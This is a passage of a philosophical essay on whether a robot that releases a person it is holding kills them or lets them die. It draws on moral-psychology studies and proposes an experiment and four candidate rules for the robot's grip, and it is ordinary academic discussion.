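In the cart experiments, participants more often called the same physical act "doing harm" when John knew what would happen. *Moral appraisals affect doing/allowing judgments* (Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2008) had already reported that people are more likely to describe behaviour as doing if they think it morally bad. *What counts as killing and what as letting die?*, an article about later research, describes their test. Participants read about a doctor whose conduct led to the death of a homeless patient. Half read that the doctor was concerned for the patient's dignity, and half that he looked down on the patient and wanted to save time and hospital resources. His behaviour was the same in both versions. Participants who condemned euthanasia were more likely to say that the doctor "ended" the patient's life.

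Rodríguez-Arias, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2020), in *How do people use ‘killing’, ‘letting die’ and related bioethical concepts?*, varied the patient's wishes instead. They recruited 184 medical students and professionals and 122 students of other subjects. Everyone read three scenarios, in which a doctor doesn't put a patient on a ventilator, takes a patient off one, or gives a lethal injection. For half the participants the patients wanted this, and for the other half they opposed it. After each scenario, participants said:

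- whether the doctor "ended the patient's life" or "allowed the patient's life to end"
- whether the doctor or the illness caused the death
- whether the doctor killed the patient, let the patient die or enabled the patient's death.

If the patient wanted to die, people tended to treat the illness as the cause and say that the doctor allowed the death. If the patient did not want to die, they tended to treat the doctor as the cause and say that the doctor ended the patient's life. This happened whether the doctor withheld a ventilator or gave an injection. Whether the doctor acted or withheld treatment had a weaker effect, which appeared only among participants from outside medicine, according to an extract from the paper posted by Ethical Psychology (2020).

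The person in the robot's grip has not asked to be dropped, so these results predict that many people will say the robot killed them, in the Caught case as well as the Lifted case. They also predict that people will tend to name the robot rather than the fall as the cause of death. But if people say "killed" because they already think the release was wrong, their answers are weak evidence that the robot did kill the person.

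There is evidence that judgments about causation also affect moral judgments. Cushman and Young (2011) argue that the difference between acting and not acting affects moral judgment mainly by changing what people take to be the cause. Someone might therefore blame the robot because they think it caused the death, while their blame is partly why they think so. Researchers couldn't separate these two effects by asking only whether the robot killed the person.

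Defenders of the distinction have a reply that Bennett anticipated. He thought it possible that people are guided by a simple and clear distinction but sometimes misapply it because something distorts their judgment. The cart experiments give this some support. When John left the rock where it was, 90% of people said he allowed the harm even if he knew about Tom, and 93% said so if he didn't. Disapproval didn't turn this plain case of allowing into doing, but it may have had a large effect on the unclear case of removing the rock. (Barry and colleagues acknowledge that the effect might come from John's knowledge itself rather than from disapproval of him.)

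The reply is less convincing about the medical scenarios. A lethal injection should be as clear a case of doing as a push, yet the patient's wishes changed how people described it too. "Ended the patient's life" may sound like an accusation, and people who approved of the injection may have been refusing to accuse the doctor rather than misunderstanding what he did.

Defenders can also cite *Intention, temporal order, and moral judgments*, by Sinnott-Armstrong, Mallon and colleagues. The agent's intention affected whether people thought an act wrong, while the order of its good and bad effects affected whether they called it a killing. If people had called whatever they condemned a killing, the two judgments should have varied together. But it would be strange for the classification to depend on the order of events. If a robot drops one person to catch two others, the first hits the floor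 after about 0.78 s, and whether the robot killed that person would depend on whether it caught the others within that time.

Colombo (2024) is more sceptical. She regards the distinction as a heuristic, a quick rule that usually helps us but can mislead us when a case is unfamiliar, controversial or short of detail. A robot letting go of someone is an unfamiliar case, and "its grip opens" leaves out most of the details that the philosophical accounts rely on. In her doctoral thesis, Colombo adds that there may not always be a fact about where the line falls. A defender of the distinction who accepts that ordinary usage is unreliable here can no longer cite what most people would say about the hard cases, but can still argue for a classification on other grounds. Woollard, for example, argues from what it takes for our bodies and possessions to belong to us.

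### Blaming robots for doing nothing

These experiments all concern human agents, and people may expect something different of a robot. Malle and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?*, gave people a dilemma in which doing nothing lets four people die and acting kills one person to save them. People expected this sacrifice more of a robot than of a human, and they blamed a robot more than a human for not making it.

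In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle and colleagues added pictures of the robots. People blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for doing nothing than for acting, but blamed a human more for acting. When the picture showed a humanoid robot, this difference between robots and humans disappeared.

If this carries over to a robot that can save two falling people only by dropping the one it holds, people might blame a plain steel gripper more for holding on than for letting go. If the same gripper were attached to something with a face, they might blame it more for letting go. A moral rule that depended on the face would be hard to defend, but a hospital that has to explain an accident to the public might need to know about the effect.

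Malle's dilemma sets one life against four, so we can't infer from it whether people would excuse a robot that let someone fall for no good reason. It also doesn't test whether people see letting a powered grip lapse as inaction. They might think that a robot holding someone is already acting, and that letting go is also an action, whether the robot opens its grip or lets it lapse.

### An experiment on the release itself

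A direct test would independently vary how the person came to be in the grip and how the grip opens, the two features that divide the philosophical accounts. Each participant would read one of four stories. In the Lifted versions, a robot picks Ana up from the floor and holds her 3 m above it. In the Caught versions, Ana falls from a roof, and the robot catches her and holds her at the same height. With the locking grip, the robot then sends a signal that opens its fingers. With the powered grip, the fingers stay closed only while the robot sends a signal, and the robot stops sending it. In every version, the robot has detected that Ana will probably die, and it could have lowered her safely. She falls and dies.

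Participants would say whether the robot killed Ana, let her die or enabled her death, and separately what caused her death and how wrong the release was. Different theories of what people respond to predict different answers to the first question:

| If people respond to | Lifted, locking | Lifted, powered | Caught, locking | Caught, powered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why Ana needed the grip | Killed | Killed | Let die | Let die |
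| Whether the robot sent a command | Killed | Let die | Killed | Let die |
| Whether the release was wrong | Killed | Killed | Killed | Killed |

The first row matches the verdicts of Foot and McMahan, and the second matches a simple action test. The third follows from the studies of moral judgment if people think all four releases are equally wrong. The experiment should also include a robot that throws Ana down and one that never tries to catch her. If people didn't say that the robot that threw her killed her and the one that never tried to catch her let her die, their answers about the four releases would be hard to interpret.

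Thirty people per story would be too few. If 60% of people said "killed" in one story and 40% did in another, the researchers would need about 95 people per story to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need about 190 per story to have the same chance of detecting that the type of grip matters 20 points more in the Lifted case than in the Caught case.

Malle's results suggest that researchers should show every participant the same picture of the robot or vary the picture deliberately. Greene and colleagues also found that participants who expected Joe's plan to turn out worse than described rated it as less acceptable. People know that many 3 m falls are survivable, so researchers should ask participants afterwards how likely they thought Ana was to die.

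If the type of grip affected the answers, a second stage could show participants both versions side by side and ask whether the difference should matter. Many might decide that it shouldn't, as people tend to do with physical force. Their first answers would then only weakly support the view that the motor command makes the release a killing.

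## Whether a robot can kill or let die, and what a rule for it must say

Earthquakes and predators can kill people, although they aren't moral agents. Persson and Savulescu use this point in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* to show that "killing" isn't a moral term. But on their analysis, letting someone die requires knowing that one could prevent the death and choosing not to. An earthquake can't do that, and perhaps a robot can't either, in which case a robot could kill people but never let them die.

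This result would be odd in the Caught case. A human rescuer who let go might say they had only let the person die. Nobody could say this of a robot, so its letting go would have to be either a killing or a mere event, like a rope snapping. When a worn rope snaps, we usually say that the fall killed the climber, not that the rope did. In the Lifted case, the robot is more like a faulty ski lift, and people might well say that the lift killed its passenger.

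### What a robot can know and choose

Philosophers disagree about whether machines can know or choose anything. Woollard sets out several positions in *The New Trolley Problem* (2023) when discussing driverless cars. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argue that acting intentionally means acting for a reason, which requires a belief or a desire. They think beliefs and desires require consciousness, which machines lack, at least for now. Woollard explains in *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* that Christian List compares driverless cars with companies. He thinks both can have beliefs and act on them, although neither has conscious experience.

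Floridi and Sanders set a much lower standard. They count a machine as a moral agent if its actions have outcomes we care about, so a web-bot that affects our email counts. But they don't think such an agent needs the mental states that moral responsibility requires. So even if a robot is a moral agent in their sense, it doesn't follow that it can let someone die.

We can describe what the robot does without settling this dispute. Suppose the controller predicts that the person will hit the floor at 7.7 m/s, compares holding on with letting go, and selects letting go. On List's view, the robot may have known and chosen, while Talbot and his co-authors would say it did neither. Either way, it differs from a robot whose sensors never registered that it was holding anyone, much as a bystander who watches someone drown differs from one who never sees them. We can say that the first robot "let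 the person die" and mean that it had this information and the alternative of holding on, without implying that anyone should blame it.

The knowledge requirement is also specific to one analysis. Persson and Savulescu don't count opening the grip as letting someone die, even when a human does it, because it changes how things are. For them, the robot's lack of knowledge matters only if it doesn't reach out to catch someone or stops renewing its hold. McMahan's definition doesn't mention knowledge, so it could cover a robot that unknowingly drops someone it caught. But the definition is for agents, so someone who denies that robots are agents won't apply it to them.

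### Which moral reasons apply to machines

Even if a robot can both kill and let die, the difference may not matter in the same way it does for a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm (2020) points out that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a human can. Reasons against doing harm that depend on the victim's status therefore arguably apply to both, but reasons that depend on the agent's point of view may not apply to a machine that has no experiences.

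Quinn defends the doctrine by arguing that your body is yours only if your say over it can override the greater needs of other people. This reason seems to protect the person whether a nurse or a robot is holding them. Samuel Scheffler instead argues that holding oneself to moral requirements involves taking special responsibility for what one does. A robot that doesn't hold itself to any requirements has no such responsibility, although its designer does.

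The permission to stop helping when it requires a personal sacrifice is also hard to extend to a robot. Woollard bases this permission on people's ownership of their own bodies. She doubts that a car owns its body in this way, and she finds plausible List's view that machines could have rights only where this served the interests of those who matter for their own sake. A bystander probably doesn't have to accept a crippled arm to save a falling stranger, but an idle robot has no comparable claim to its arm. Its owner may still object to paying for a new one.

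Geoff Keeling gives an example in which a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. A driverless car can brake, in which case the crowd will die, or drive into the motorcyclist, killing him and saving them. Keeling thinks it would be too demanding to require the car to intervene. Woollard asks for whom it would be too demanding if the car is empty. The programmers have to specify some response anyway, so requiring one response rather than another doesn't normally ask more of them. It might ask too much if they risked prosecution or if the behaviour were very hard to program. Otherwise, she thinks, society could reasonably make minimising deaths a condition of letting such cars on the road. (She leaves open whether killing the motorcyclist would be permissible.)

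If the car has a passenger, the passenger needs protection too. Woollard observes that nobody is asking the passenger to do anything, but the car would carry them into danger. The passenger is therefore protected by a constraint against harming them, not by a permission to refuse help. The same applies to a person in a robot's grip. If the robot could catch someone else only by swinging the first person hard against a wall, the first person would have a claim against being swung, even though the robot would have no right of its own to refuse.

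The gap between killing and letting die may be narrower for a robot than for a human being. A robot has no life of its own to lead, which makes letting someone die harder to justify, while killing is no easier to justify.

Talbot and his co-authors would narrow the gap further. They think machines can't do wrong but can bring about good or bad outcomes, so the best world is one in which machines produce the best consequences. They don't immediately conclude that we should build such machines. Woollard replies with the case of a driverless car that is taking a dying passenger to hospital down a narrow road when it comes to a trapped pedestrian. She thinks the car must stop, and that the simplest explanation is that driving on would be doing harm.

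Her verdict is hard to dispute, but the case involves a choice between one life and another, so it doesn't show how strong the constraint is when five lives are at stake. Talbot and his co-authors could also say that cars that always stop for pedestrians have better results, because people need to trust them.

### The designer, the operator and the robot

The victim's status can't be the whole explanation of the constraint. Lightning that strikes you doesn't violate your rights, although your body is just as much yours. Woollard suggests that a robot could differ from lightning because a human agent might be acting through it, or because we might adopt a convention of treating it as an agent. She thinks we could legitimately extend the constraint to robots in either case. A claim against a rain cloud would be meaningless, and a claim that other people protect you from clouds would give you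 authority over their bodies. A claim against being harmed by robots has neither problem.

Whether a person does harm or merely allows it is less clear when they act through a machine. Quinn's train example suggests that the answer depends on control and intention, but Woollard thinks these are neither sufficient nor necessary for doing harm. Suppose a log is rolling towards your enemy, and you could stop it with a stone but want it to hit him. You have control and a bad intention, yet you only allow the harm. Suppose instead that your car skids towards a pedestrian and you are too frightened to swerve. You don't intend the collision, but you do harm, because we treat a car as an extension of its driver's body.

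Nobody has quite this relation to an autonomous machine. Woollard thinks we may need conventions about who counts as doing what the machine does, and that existing concepts may not determine a single correct answer. But she rejects a convention under which nobody does harm when a driverless car runs someone over.

For the robot, such conventions would have to cover at least two people. Suppose a designer programs it to drop anyone it is holding if this frees an arm to save two others. The designer can't call one policy an action and the other an inaction, because "hold" and "release" are both instructions in a program. Talbot and his co-authors find it hard to see how designing and deploying a machine that will kill someone could be less wrong than killing them oneself. Woollard thinks we can't simply assume the two are equivalent. The designer may never know who the robot is holding. The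 designer can also work out the policy with other people over several months, and so has less excuse for a bad choice than someone who has to decide in a second.

An operator who orders a particular release is more like the driver of a car. Since the robot carries out the order, it would be strange to say that the operator merely failed to prevent the fall. An operator who watches the robot follow the designer's policy and doesn't override it is harder to classify. They could be like the frightened driver, who does harm, or like the person who watches the log. If the hospital has put them in charge of the robot's movements, they seem more like the driver.

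Sven Nyholm, whose work Woollard discusses, proposes keeping people responsible by designing machines that they can adjust and switch off. He regards such machines as working under human supervision, so we can judge their supervisors roughly as we judge people in charge of subordinates. This is sensible, but switching off a robot with a powered grip doesn't help the person it is holding, so the supervisor also needs a control that makes the robot lower that person.

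Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, propose a "Partnership Principle": you may use an autonomous robot for a task only if you know or reasonably believe that it won't violate your own obligations in carrying it out. A nurse who may not drop a patient can't escape that obligation by having a robot do the lifting. The principle has exceptions where little is at stake, as when a robot vacuum cleaner bumps into someone's toe.

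The principle sets a minimum, however. A nurse may let go of a patient if her back gives out and holding on would cripple her. It doesn't follow that a robot may let go to avoid damage to its motor.

### Four rules for the grip

A rule for the robot has to give an answer in cases where philosophers disagree about the right description. Four candidates are:

- **Action rule:** never act so as to cause a death.
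- **Absence rule:** never leave a person worse off than if the robot had been absent.
- **Support rule:** never withdraw support that a person depends on.
- **Holding rule:** once holding someone, keep hold until they are safely supported.

In the table, the fall will be fatal, the robot is able to hold on, and the powered grip opens when the controller stops renewing the hold. Where the robot is supposed absent, it is absent from before it would first have touched the person.

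| What the robot does | Action rule | Absence rule | Support rule | Holding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifted case: opens a locking grip | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Lifted case: lets a powered grip lapse | Permits | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Caught case: opens a locking grip | Forbids | Permits | Forbids | Forbids |
| Caught case: lets a powered grip lapse | Permits | Permits | Forbids | Forbids |
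| Outsider case: obeys a stranger's order to open a locking grip | Forbids | Forbids only if it lifted the person | Forbids | Forbids |
| Never tries to catch a falling person | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits |

The action rule makes a person's safety depend on the type of grip. It also allows the trick with the dropped weight in Asimov's story. A programmer could fix the first problem by counting failing to renew the grip as an action, but would then need to explain why failing to catch someone isn't one.

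The absence rule gives the same answer for both grips. It also protects someone who let go of a gutter because the robot had hold of them. But it lets a robot catch someone and then drop them for no reason. A rescue robot that did this would be useless, and people would have good reason to keep away from it.

The support rule forbids this, provided that "withdraw" includes letting a hold lapse. Its main fault is that it is too broad. A machine that helps patients learn to walk has to reduce its support while they still partly depend on it. A ventilator may have to stop at the request of a patient who depends on it. The rule would forbid both unless it listed exceptions for consent and treatment.

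The holding rule is narrower and specifies a result rather than a command, so the engineer can't avoid it by changing the grip. It requires the robot to start lowering someone while it still has enough charge to finish. If a second robot is taking over, the first must keep its grip until the second has a secure hold. If a stranger bypasses the controller and opens the fingers, the controller hasn't let go, but under the rule it has a reason to try to close them again.

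This rule needs an exception too, because holding on can be more dangerous than letting go. If the robot is crushing the person's ribs or toppling into a fire, it should release them in whatever way is least likely to hurt them. The robot also can't follow the rule if it is holding two people and has only enough power left to hold one, so the designer has to decide in advance what it should do.

None of the four rules requires the robot to catch anyone. Under the holding rule, a badly designed robot could have a reason not to try, since catching someone would tie up its arm. A separate rule should require it to catch people when it can do so without endangering others. Woollard's argument about conditions for using the roads suggests that a regulator could impose this rule on anyone who sells such robots, even if catching someone sometimes wrecks the robot's arm.

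### Published rules and harm through inaction

The full version of Asimov's First Law also covers inaction, so it would forbid all the releases in the table and require the robot to catch people. Hutler and colleagues object that the law blurs two principles of medical ethics, avoiding harm and providing aid. They propose that rules for healthcare robots start with the first, "do no harm".

They say this principle gives more weight to not causing harm through action than to preventing harm, but they don't apply the distinction mechanically. They argue that once a robot has begun a task, failing to complete it can directly cause harm. In their example, a surgical robot leaves a sponge inside a patient, who then gets an infection. The robot has caused the infection, even though its error was failing to remove the sponge.

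This supports the holding rule better than the action rule. A robot that has lifted a patient has begun a task that ends with setting the patient down, so letting a powered grip lapse would cause harm just as opening a locking grip would. The same seems true of a catch, since a rescue isn't complete while the person is still 3 m up. But Hutler and colleagues say only that failing to finish a task is "arguably (in some cases)" a cause of harm, and they don't discuss a robot that drops someone.

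They also limit the harms a robot must prevent to a "sphere of responsibility", which depends on its task and abilities. A care robot that can't climb stairs isn't responsible for preventing a fall on the floor above, but if it can detect the fall, it may be responsible for calling an ambulance. A lifting robot could be responsible for catching people within its reach but not for patrolling the building. Responsibility here means only what the robot's program should take into account. It doesn't imply that anyone could blame the robot.

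The 2025 ISO standard for industrial robots doesn't fill the gap, because it excludes lifting people.

### When holding on costs five lives

Suppose five people are about to fall and the robot can save them only with the arm that is holding one other person. None of the four rules depends on the number of lives at stake, so every answer in the table stays the same. The robot can no longer obey Asimov's First Law, because it must either injure the one or let the five come to harm.

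In the Lifted case, the holding rule agrees with most of the accounts that give moral weight to killing. Hutler and colleagues also say "do no harm" would not allow killing one person to save five. But in the Caught case, the rule is stricter than Foot or McMahan would be. If a doctor may move a respirator from one patient to five, it is hard to see why a rescue robot may never let go of one person to catch five.

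That doesn't mean the robot may treat the person it caught like any other falling person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from Kamm in which a trolley is heading for five people and a bystander could turn it towards five others. The bystander clearly must not turn it, even though five people would die either way. Likewise, it seems wrong for a robot to drop one person it has caught merely to catch another. So the holding rule looks right as a default even in the Caught case, and the dispute is about how many lives could override it.

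One argument for an exception is based on each person's chance of surviving, judged before anyone falls. Suppose six climbers use the same wall, and each is equally likely to be the one in the robot's grip when the other five fall. Each has a 1 in 6 chance of surviving if the robot always holds on, and a 5 in 6 chance if it lets go to catch the five, so all six have a reason to want the exception. The argument is much weaker in a hospital, where a patient whom the robot lifts every day is more likely to be the person it drops than one of the five it saves.

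False alarms are a strong argument against the exception. Suppose a real emergency of this kind occurs once in 100,000 holds, and the robot raises a false alarm once in 1,000 holds. In 100,000 holds, it would drop about 101 people to save at most five. If every drop is fatal and every catch succeeds, the exception saves lives overall only if there are fewer than four false alarms per 100,000 holds. A designer who can't show that the robot is this reliable should make it hold on.

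The designer could instead let an authorised operator order the release. A person who can answer for the decision would then make it, and might notice that the robot has mistaken coats on a rail for five people. An operator would have time to do this if a scaffold were slowly starting to lean, but not if the five were already falling.
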